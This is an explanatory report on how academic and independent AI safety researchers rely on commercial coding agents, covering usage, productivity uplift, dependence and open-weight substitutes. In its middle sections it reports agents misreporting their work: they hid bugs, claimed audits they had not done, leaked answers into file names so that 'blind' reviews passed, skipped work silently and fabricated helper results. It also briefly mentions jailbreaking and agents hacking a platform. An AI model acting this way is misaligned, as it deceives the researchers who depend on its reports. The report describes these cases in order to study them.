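# How academic and independent AI safety researchers depend on commercial AI assistants

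## Outside safety researchers and the AI systems they rent

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research is the part concerned with whether a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. Some of this work is done at frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Outside researchers do the rest at universities, in fellowships, at nonprofits or on their own. Hardly any of them could afford to train a frontier model, so they rent access to one. They use the rented assistant to write much of their code and run many of their experiments, and the company that supplies it is often the company whose models they are examining.

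### Who works outside the labs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, at 68 active organisations. It lists 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the great majority elsewhere. This split is rough, because the headcounts were estimated from the websites of organisations found with an AI search tool. One nonprofit, Apart Research, appears twice with different headcounts, and a commenter who works on safety in academia pointed out that the method misses researchers whose groups do not call themselves safety groups. If so, the outside share is higher, though the lab figures may well be too low as well.

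University groups usually consist of a professor and some doctoral students. The same table shows ten people each at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and twelve in David Bau's group, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

Newcomers commonly enter the field through a fellowship. The best known is MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that places people with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 631 participants since late 2021. A cohort now has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and roughly one in eighteen got an offer. MATS used a language model for the first round of screening. In autumn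 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Fellows receive a stipend, housing and a compute budget for rented processors and model use. Most who ask for another six to twelve months of funding get it, and MATS has added a residency of up to two years for longer projects.

Many MATS mentors work at AI labs. The call for the winter 2027 cohort lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first, ahead of Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A MATS fellow is therefore an outside researcher who may take weekly direction from someone on a frontier lab's in-house safety or alignment team.

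By MATS's count, 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a startup in the area. Their employers include the three big labs, the UK government's AI Security Institute, nonprofits and academic groups. These figures come from the programme itself, and MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, with 123 respondents, leans heavily towards the engaged and successful. MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension reports less flattering results. By the end of that year, a third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were in a PhD programme and 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but the retrospective records no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded.

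Among the nonprofits, Redwood Research studies how to handle AI systems that act against their developers. It introduced the field of AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. It also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. In August 2026, two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist published a joint investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

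Transluce, another nonprofit, builds open tools for understanding AI systems. Its founders wrote at its launch that the public should have a say in how a model is judged safe to release. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. It began under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with owners and a stated public purpose, and that it had raised money from investors to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026).

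Some researchers work without an institutional affiliation. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, from early 2025, describes how John Hughes and Ethan Perez run experiments. Hughes was then an independent researcher and a former MATS fellow, and Perez worked at Anthropic.

The groups overlap a good deal. Jacob Steinhardt's mentor profile, MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists him as both chief executive of Transluce and an assistant professor at Berkeley. Apollo's chief executive was mentored at MATS by an Anthropic researcher. "Outside" describes who pays a person's salary, and it is a poor guide to whom that person talks to or publishes with.

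### Models, tokens and coding agents

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a large language model with some software around it. The model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. The largest models run on machines the companies own or rent, and the user's computer only sends and receives text.

One of the two main ways to pay for this is a subscription, which suits a person working at a keyboard. Anthropic says its Max plan, for instance, costs $100 a month and includes its coding tool. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes one usage limit that resets every five hours on most plans and another that resets each week. A subscriber who reaches either limit can wait or switch to usage credits and pay for extra use as it happens. The strongest models have tighter limits. On the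 cheaper Pro plan, Anthropic offers its Fable models only through usage credits.

The second way is the API (application programming interface), through which a program sends requests to the model. Researchers need it because an experiment may consist of thousands of requests, too many to type into a chat window. The company bills by the token, a fragment of text. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. In late 2026, Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Many models first write out reasoning that the user never sees, and those tokens are billed as output too.

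Researchers can also avoid the frontier labs' services by using an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers fixed by training) anyone can download. Running one still requires powerful processors. Hughes and Perez rented theirs from RunPod. For people who would rather not manage machines, they recommended Together AI, which runs open models and sells access to them through an API. Having the parameters lets a researcher retrain the model or look at its internal states, which the ordinary API to a closed model does not allow.

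A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs a language model in a loop. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. By itself, the model can only produce text. The surrounding software, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command, and adds the results to the model's next input. If asked to fix a program's failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the error message, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The user can interrupt at any time and set which kinds of action need approval first.

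Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether models abandon a correct answer when the user claims to know better. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found it in five leading assistants in a 2023 paper that MATS features among its fellows' work. In a few sentences, the student asks an AI assistant to take the 200 trivia questions in a folder, put each one to three models, once plainly and once with a remark that the user is fairly sure of a particular wrong answer, and plot how often each model goes from right to wrong.

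The agent looks through the folder and finds the questions, along with an old script for sending requests. It writes a new script and tries it on five questions. One model answers in full sentences instead of the single word the script looks for, so the script marks correct answers as wrong. The agent reads the output, rewrites the part that extracts the answers and runs the five questions again. Then it sends all 1,200 requests through the APIs, saves the replies, counts the changes and draws a bar chart. The student reads twenty of the replies to check whether they support the apparent result in the chart, and asks for another run in which the user claims to be a professor.

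If a typical question takes 100 tokens and a typical reply 200, the 1,200 exchanges cost just under $11 at Fable 5.2's prices. The agent's own reading and writing cost extra or count against the student's subscription limits.

### Using a model and studying it

The student in the example used Claude Code as a tool to write the script, while the three models that answered trivia questions were the objects of study. If Claude Code disappeared, the student could write the script with Codex, or by hand over several days, and the finding should be the same. But the student could not replace any of the three models if its supplier withdrew it, because studying a particular model requires access to it.

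Safety researchers depend on commercial assistants mainly as tools for their own work, but this use is hard to separate from testing the models, since a single arrangement often covers both. METR is the clearest case. It accepts no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, which it says go to evaluations, research and engineering. METR can therefore use the same free tokens to test a company's model and to write the software for the test.

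Individual researchers mix the two purposes on a smaller scale. Hughes and Perez advised colleagues to pay for ChatGPT or Claude because anyone who studies language models should talk to the best ones constantly and know what they can do. They thought Devin, an early coding agent that cost $500 a month, was worth the money only for teams sharing it or researchers wanting to demonstrate misaligned behaviour in it.

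Restrictions can affect researchers both when they study a model and when they use it as a tool. Anthropic redirects many cybersecurity and biology requests from Fable 5.2 to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. This may affect a researcher who wants to measure the model's hacking ability, or one who only wants help writing a hacking test for another model.

### From code completion to agents

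The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, completed the line a programmer was typing. They saved keystrokes and supplied commands that programmers only half remembered, but the programmer was still the program's author in the ordinary sense. When chat assistants arrived, programmers also began pasting in code and asking what was wrong with it.

By early 2025, editors such as Cursor combined chat with code completion. Users could highlight code and ask for a rewrite, chat about the project in a side panel, or accept suggested completions. Hughes and Perez called code-assisting tools "essential" to their projects and rated Cursor, at $20 a month, the best value on a long list of software. Their guide was meant partly for new MATS fellows, so it encouraged people entering the field to use these tools too.

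Their account of how they work also explains the enthusiasm, because research made of short throwaway programs has a lot to gain from a machine that can write them. When Perez judges a collaborator, he puts 70% of the weight on getting ideas to work quickly, and he spends about three quarters of his own time on fast, rough tests of whether an idea is worth pursuing. One of his known results, many-shot jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules by filling a long prompt with examples of rule-breaking), started as about fifty lines of code in a notebook.

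Agents were the weak item on the 2025 list. The pair found that Devin could work on a task alone, but not yet seamlessly. It once got stuck because it was checking code against the wrong version of Python. The pair still expected that automated research would eventually run through tools like it.

The products have since moved a long way in that direction. Claude Code works across a whole project, while older assistants inside an editor had access only to the open file. Anthropic now recommends Fable 5.2 for research loops, in which the model changes something in an experiment, measures the effect and tries again. It reports that in its own tests the model worked for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. These results come from the company selling the model, but the unit of work on offer has clearly changed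 in under two years, from a block of code to an experiment.

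## How much outside research now runs through commercial agents

*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that a researcher at METR, an independent AI safety nonprofit, collected from seven of its technical staff. All are from January 2026, or about 760 per person in a month. Because the count comes from the agent's logs rather than from memory, it is better evidence of use than a survey answer. But it covers seven people at one organisation and leaves out other coding agents, chat assistants and work done by hand. The transcripts show that these seven people used Claude Code routinely, but not what share of METR's work the agent did.

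### A fellow's account, task by task

Transcript counts don't show which jobs an agent does well, but a fellow in the January to March 2026 MATS cohort published a much fuller description. They had never used a GPU, the type of processor used to train and run models, before the programme, and they used Claude Code for all their coding during it.

The agent was very good at writing working code fast. It also wrote small utilities, such as a viewer that made chat data readable in the terminal, and could start long jobs on rented machines and check on them later. For charts, the fellow had it write a script that produced an interactive web page. The fellow had first tried notebooks, documents in which a researcher runs code one block at a time, and found Claude very bad at them. *You and your research agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this trouble to the way agents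 run code. A notebook keeps a large model loaded between runs, but most agents run a whole script from the top, so a trivial error just after the model has loaded can waste several minutes.

How much work the fellow could delegate depended on how much they could supervise. After some bad experiences, they settled on two agents working on unrelated experiments, with a third or fourth sometimes drawing graphs or collecting data. When they tried four experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws because the fellow could not keep the designs in mind well enough to check each agent's work.

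The checking was necessary because the agent hid bugs and judged its own results poorly. If an evaluation succeeded in two cases out of four, it might dismiss the two failures as noise and continue.

Claude did worse at making datasets. Many safety experiments need examples of a model showing some trait, so the fellow would ask Claude to have another model write them and then to audit the result. Claude would say the dataset was good, but when the fellow read it, the trait was often faint, or the responses discussed the trait instead of showing it. In some cases Claude had only searched for words associated with the trait and had not read the responses, though it wrote as if it had done a thorough audit.

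The most striking example is the "blind" reviews, in which the fellow wanted fresh copies of the agent to compare two datasets and guess which behaviour appeared in only one of them. Claude frequently put the answer in the file name. The reviewer would open a file labelled as examples of sycophancy and report finding sycophancy, and Claude would then report a successful blind review. A researcher who read only Claude's report would have mistaken a worthless test for strong confirmation.

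Claude also cut corners on repetitive work, such as reading 150 responses one by one. The fellow worked around this by having it write a script that sent each response to another model for grading. Even then, Claude often checked fewer than a tenth of the responses and stopped.

This is one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models, and the fellow did not give the same jobs to a rival's agent. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had made much the same complaint in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes how Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of a task and reported it finished. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, and it often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. When he asked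 whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped Greenblatt in simple cases. In harder cases, the reviewer tended to accept the first copy's write-up, and it occasionally missed the exact kind of cheating he had told it to look for. He thinks such faults damage safety research somewhat more than work on AI capabilities, because more of the safety research is hard to check, though he considers the difference modest at present.

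His use is unusual because he runs agents unsupervised for long stretches on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person watching. He had also heard that Codex oversells less, and he gave a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would diminish greatly within a year. A lab employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* objected to its mood but not to any particular claim.

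### How common such use is

The day after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, another safety researcher wrote that nearly everyone working on technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents. This is the broadest statement about the field, but the researcher gave no count. The researcher was also arguing against limits Anthropic had placed on the model, and so had reason to stress how much researchers stood to lose. However, the researcher had spent the day discussing the matter with many friends who do safety research.

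Accounts from training programmes and universities mostly fit the claim. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells participants in the organisation's safety courses to code with AI because the most productive safety researchers do. This advice isn't based on measurement, but it means some newcomers learn to work this way from the start.

Woods (2026) found in *Ask CSAIL* that Claude Code and Codex were the default for students and faculty writing prototypes at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Few of the people she quotes work on safety. One of them, Michael Cafarella, had not yet used the agents successfully for code he really cared about, and most of what he made with them was disposable. This limitation would matter more to a software company than to a safety researcher, because much of the research that Hughes and Perez described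 consists of disposable code.

Surveys have measured the use of commercial agents among neighbouring groups. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, of whom 129 were academics or doctoral students and 71 were researchers outside academia. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. That figure can't be used to estimate the share among researchers in general, because METR recruited many participants through GitHub, academic directories and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

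*Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a larger survey of academics by Anthropic, which sells coding agents. It covered 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Participants were recruited for a study that offered access to Claude Max accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. Even so, while 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app.

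The differences between groups were large:

| Group | Regular use of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% |
| Political scientists | 25% |
| Public health researchers | 6% |
| Education researchers | 4% |
| Doctoral students and postdocs, all fields | just over 25% |
| Tenured professors, all fields | less than half the rate of doctoral students and postdocs |

People with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names, and the gap remained when comparing people in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use agents than other researchers.

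Safety researchers outside the labs resemble the heavy users in that many are early in their careers, nearly all the technical ones write code, and they study language models. Their rate is therefore likely to be well above 20%, and the testimony suggests it is far above that. But use may vary more within the field than "nearly everyone" implies, as it does in social science. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 28% of academic researchers in general used AI agents daily in April 2026, compared with 40% of developers.

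### What the agents add to a researcher's output

Heavy use does not prove that people get more done. The usual measure of productivity gains is uplift, which is how many times more work a person completes with AI than without it. METR has tried to measure something close to uplift in randomised trials of software developers.

METR's early 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

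METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals around both estimates range from a sizeable saving to a 9% slowdown, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to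 $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

The refusals show how far people rely on these tools better than the estimates do. METR's survey also suggests reliance, since the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because it had Claude estimate the respondents' salaries and some people offered more than their entire pay.

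The same respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and made them 3 times as fast. METR asked about both because people are tempted to do extra work when they have AI. A researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but it might barely help the project. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points, and METR tentatively thinks this made their estimates more accurate. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

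METR's January transcripts bear more directly on safety research. METR compared the time its staff spent on each task with a language model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The seven people saved time by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13. The person who saved the most time usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly used one.

METR regards these factors as a soft upper limit on real uplift. In one check of eight code changes, the staff member would not have done about half the estimated work without AI. Also, no one spends the whole day working with an agent. In METR's example, a researcher who works four times faster during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings has an uplift of 2.5 for the day.

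The gains also depend on the type of experiment. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes how one safety researcher lowered an estimate of the gains after moving from toy models to real ones. Training took longer and the evaluations gave less clear answers, and faster coding helps little with either problem. The researcher still thought that six to twelve months of better tools might speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times, which is close to what METR's respondents reported. It is also close to the estimate by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree.

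Given these figures, it is plausible that outside safety researchers see a modest gain, perhaps less than a factor of two. A tenfold gain across a whole research project looks very unlikely.

### When an agent gets the whole project

A stricter test is to give an agent a research question and let it work without help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up their findings. One paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other, from a team at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles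 its usual data.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The only technical problem they could not fix themselves was a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

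On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a two and the Toronto paper a one, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but discarded them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The Toronto agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

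Both agents had AI reviewers, and neither agent's own reviewer ever recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also drifted from their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

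There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result, which covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Several of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. The team could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Later models may do better. Even so, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and more computing time would not have fixed those problems.

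Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments, which is better behavior than the MATS fellow's experience would suggest. This may be partly because they had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which a helper had made up or misreported a result.

Agents do much better when a problem comes with a score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten alignment failures, testing a remedy, reading the score and trying again. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the 28 human safety researchers. The humans had up to eight hours to devise their methods but could not revise them after a test, so the comparison was uneven. Anthropic interprets the result as support for having Claude find promising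 methods and people refine them.

### What researchers hand over and what they keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do and what counts as finished, while Claude makes about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. The numbers are rough because the users came from many occupations and a model did the classifying. Researchers report a similar division of work. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), a survey of 457 software engineering researchers, nearly three-quarters used generative AI for research, mostly for writing support, summaries and code, and much less for designing studies or collecting data.

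In a typical safety project, the agent writes and debugs the code, launches the runs and draws the charts. It may also do a first pass through the literature. Increasingly, it also runs the quick test of whether an idea deserves more work, which junior people used to do. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), said that he used to put such a test together clumsily himself or ask a student to run it, but now needs only Claude Code and a few days of processor time.

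The researcher still chooses the question, decides what evidence would settle it and recognises when an approach isn't working. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at these tasks. It is less clear whether building datasets and grading responses should be left to agents. People delegate both, but the MATS fellow's experience suggests that someone still has to read the data.

That reading now takes up much of the time that the agents save. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes the same change in the physical sciences, where the bottleneck is shifting from writing code to verifying it. Tan argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the difficulty was now reviewing and trusting what agents produced, rather than getting them to run experiments. He is building a system to automate part of that review by checking whether an agent followed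 its plan, whether its experiments replicate and whether its findings generalize. Greenblatt's trouble with gullible reviewers suggests that such a system will itself need a good deal of checking.

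## When use becomes dependence, and what could replace the tools

A group's dependence on a tool is the share of its output that it would lose if the supplier withdrew the tool and the group switched to the best available substitute. If *u* is the group's uplift with its present tool and *s* its uplift with the substitute, dependence is 1 − *s*/*u*. A researcher can therefore use a coding agent all day and depend on it very little, if another agent does the job almost as well.

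Suppose a group does twice as much research with its agent as it would without AI, an uplift of 2. If it loses the agent but can switch to a tool with an uplift of 1.8, its output falls by a tenth. If it has no substitute, its output falls by half. A survey of how often people use agents would show no difference between the two situations.

| Situation | Uplift now | Uplift after withdrawal | Output lost |
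|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, good substitute | 2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Light use, no substitute | 1.2 | 1 | 17% |
| Heavy use, no substitute | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Heavy use, no substitute, nobody who codes well unaided | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |

The light user here is more dependent than the heavy user who has a good substitute. The last row uses a competent programmer working without AI as the baseline of 1, and a group without that level of programming skill falls below 1.

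Estimates of how much AI increases the value of work give a rough upper limit on what a group would lose without it. If AI makes work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, as METR's survey respondents thought, a group that lost access altogether would lose 29% to 50% of the value of its AI-assisted work, provided its members could still work without AI. The true limit may be lower, since such self-reports probably overstate the gain.

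The formula leaves out the time it takes to switch. If a fellow on a twelve-week programme spends the first week setting up a new tool and then works at nine-tenths of the old rate, they finish with 9.9 weeks' worth of research instead of 12, a loss of 17.5%. Losing a week would make little difference to a doctoral student with four years left.

### From one closed account to no agents at all

If one vendor closes a group's account, the group can move to a rival. How long this takes depends on what the group has built around the old model. For comparison, the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once, but would need six months to replace one that it had embedded in a larger system (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

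A coding agent is usually easy to replace because it works on ordinary files, which stay on the researcher's machine when the researcher switches to another tool. A model that grades thousands of responses in an experiment is harder to replace because a new grader may be stricter or more lenient. The researcher then has to regrade some of the old responses to tell whether a change in the results came from the experiment or the grader.

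If every vendor withdrew its newest model but left the previous one, the group would go back to the tool it was using a few months earlier and lose only the progress made since. METR's trial in early 2025 found no speed-up from AI, and the range its survey respondents gave for AI's value in 2026 topped out at 2x. If uplift grew at a steady percentage rate from 1x to 2x over those roughly two years, using a model four months behind the newest would reduce a group's output by about 11%, and using one ten months behind would reduce it by about 25%. These estimates are rough because progress is uneven. A new model may be the first that can run experiments unattended for days, and the older model would hardly be a substitute for a project built around that ability.

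If all commercial agents vanished, research groups would still have open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The loss would depend on how far those models lag behind the commercial ones and whether the groups could get the hardware to run them.

The fourth case is a group that no longer has an engineer who can work without an agent. Such a group may do well for years and discover the problem only when the agent stops working.

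### Losing the skill, or never learning it

An experienced programmer who has let an agent write all their code for a year is out of practice, but would probably regain their skills in weeks. Someone who entered the field using an agent, as BlueDot Impact advises its course participants to do, may never have learned to program without one.

It is hard to tell how much skill AI users have lost. Some developers in METR's second trial refused to work without AI, but that is weak evidence that they couldn't.

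Researchers need the skill even while the agents are running, because they have to check the agents' work. One developer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a much smaller Qwen model from Alibaba wrote that they sometimes chose the smaller one when they wanted to keep understanding the code. It still did much of the boring work, but it was weak enough that they had to supervise it closely. A group could also maintain the skill by having one or two members write a small experiment by hand now and then. This would slow the group down somewhat, but it would keep them out of the situation described in the last row of the table.

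### Rival agents, weaker models and hired engineers

Claude Code and Codex are the obvious replacements for each other. Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same failures in both when they gave them a whole research project, which suggests that the two have similar limitations. Benchmarks show a modest gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. This gap doesn't translate directly into research output, but it seems fair to guess that switching from Claude Code to Codex would reduce the uplift from 2 to 1.8.

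But many researchers have never tested this substitute. The MATS fellow did not try Codex, partly because nobody had told them it was much better than Claude Code. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it means that a researcher who suddenly loses access to one has to learn the other at short notice. Using the rival's agent for an occasional project would make the switch faster.

Moving to a weaker model from the same company is simpler still, because researchers keep the same account, software and habits. Since June 2026, Anthropic's own service has sent some blocked Fable requests to an older model, at first Opus 4.8. A weaker model doesn't help a group whose account the company has closed.

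Hired engineers are the only substitute that needs no AI supplier, and they are very expensive. If agents double the output of five researchers, replacing the agents would take about five more people of similar ability, so the group would pay five extra salaries instead of five subscriptions. Recruiting can also take longer than a fellowship lasts. Most engineers now use agents themselves, so if everyone lost access to agents, engineers would slow down just as demand for them rose.

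This arithmetic doesn't account for the chance that a good engineer will notice when an experiment makes no sense, which agents often miss. For a group that already produces more results than it can check, an engineer could be worth more than an additional agent.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the strongest open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated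 score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. The more important one here is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. The other reason is that leading labs keep some of their strongest models to themselves, which matters little here because outside researchers can't rent unreleased models.

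The same pattern appears in programming. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested what was probably the strongest open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, it scored 75.3%, against 81.0% for the newer GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

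Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. A researcher who chooses a substitute from published scores could therefore end up with a weaker model than expected. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

Estimates of the lag in hacking ability, which matters to researchers who study cyber risks, are similar. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

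The strongest challenger since then is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. It appears to lag the best closed models by very little. Moonshot AI reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that it scored 55 on the general index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, three points behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other closed model he listed.

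By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model at 46 to 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Kimi's own score had fallen, which better rivals can't explain, so either the index changed or one of the reports is wrong. Given how GLM-5.2 did on the private coding test, a lag of four to ten months is still a safer assumption than no lag. If uplift grows steadily, as assumed earlier, that lag would reduce output by 11% to 25%.

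The lag could also grow. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing might delay Z.ai's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

### Running one as a coding agent

To replace Claude Code with an open-weight model, a researcher needs the model's weights, a program that loads them and answers requests, and a harness. The last two are easy to get. TechInformed lists three serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Many harnesses can send requests to any server that uses OpenAI's API format.

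The hardware is the difficult part. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which keeps the computation manageable, but all of them must fit in memory, where they take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors that CAISI rented to run GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill about twenty. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut this to about ten but might reduce quality. The MATS fellow often could not find even eight free processors of the previous kind in the data centre that held their files.

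A small group will therefore usually pay a company to host the model. Moonshot's own API costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5. The group then depends again on a supplier that can close its account, although several companies may offer the same model, and the group can switch between them without changing anything else. Moonshot also has some control over this market, because its licence for Kimi K3 requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it. A university that runs the model for its own staff doesn't need one.

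Groups can also settle for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, one desktop computer could now run something close to the best models of late 2025. Such a model would still be useful, since METR's staff were already saving a good deal of time with Claude Code in January 2026.

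An open-weight model is the better first choice for some safety research. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in a set that involved building software exploits, so someone writing a hacking test could use it without interruption.

### The best ones are Chinese

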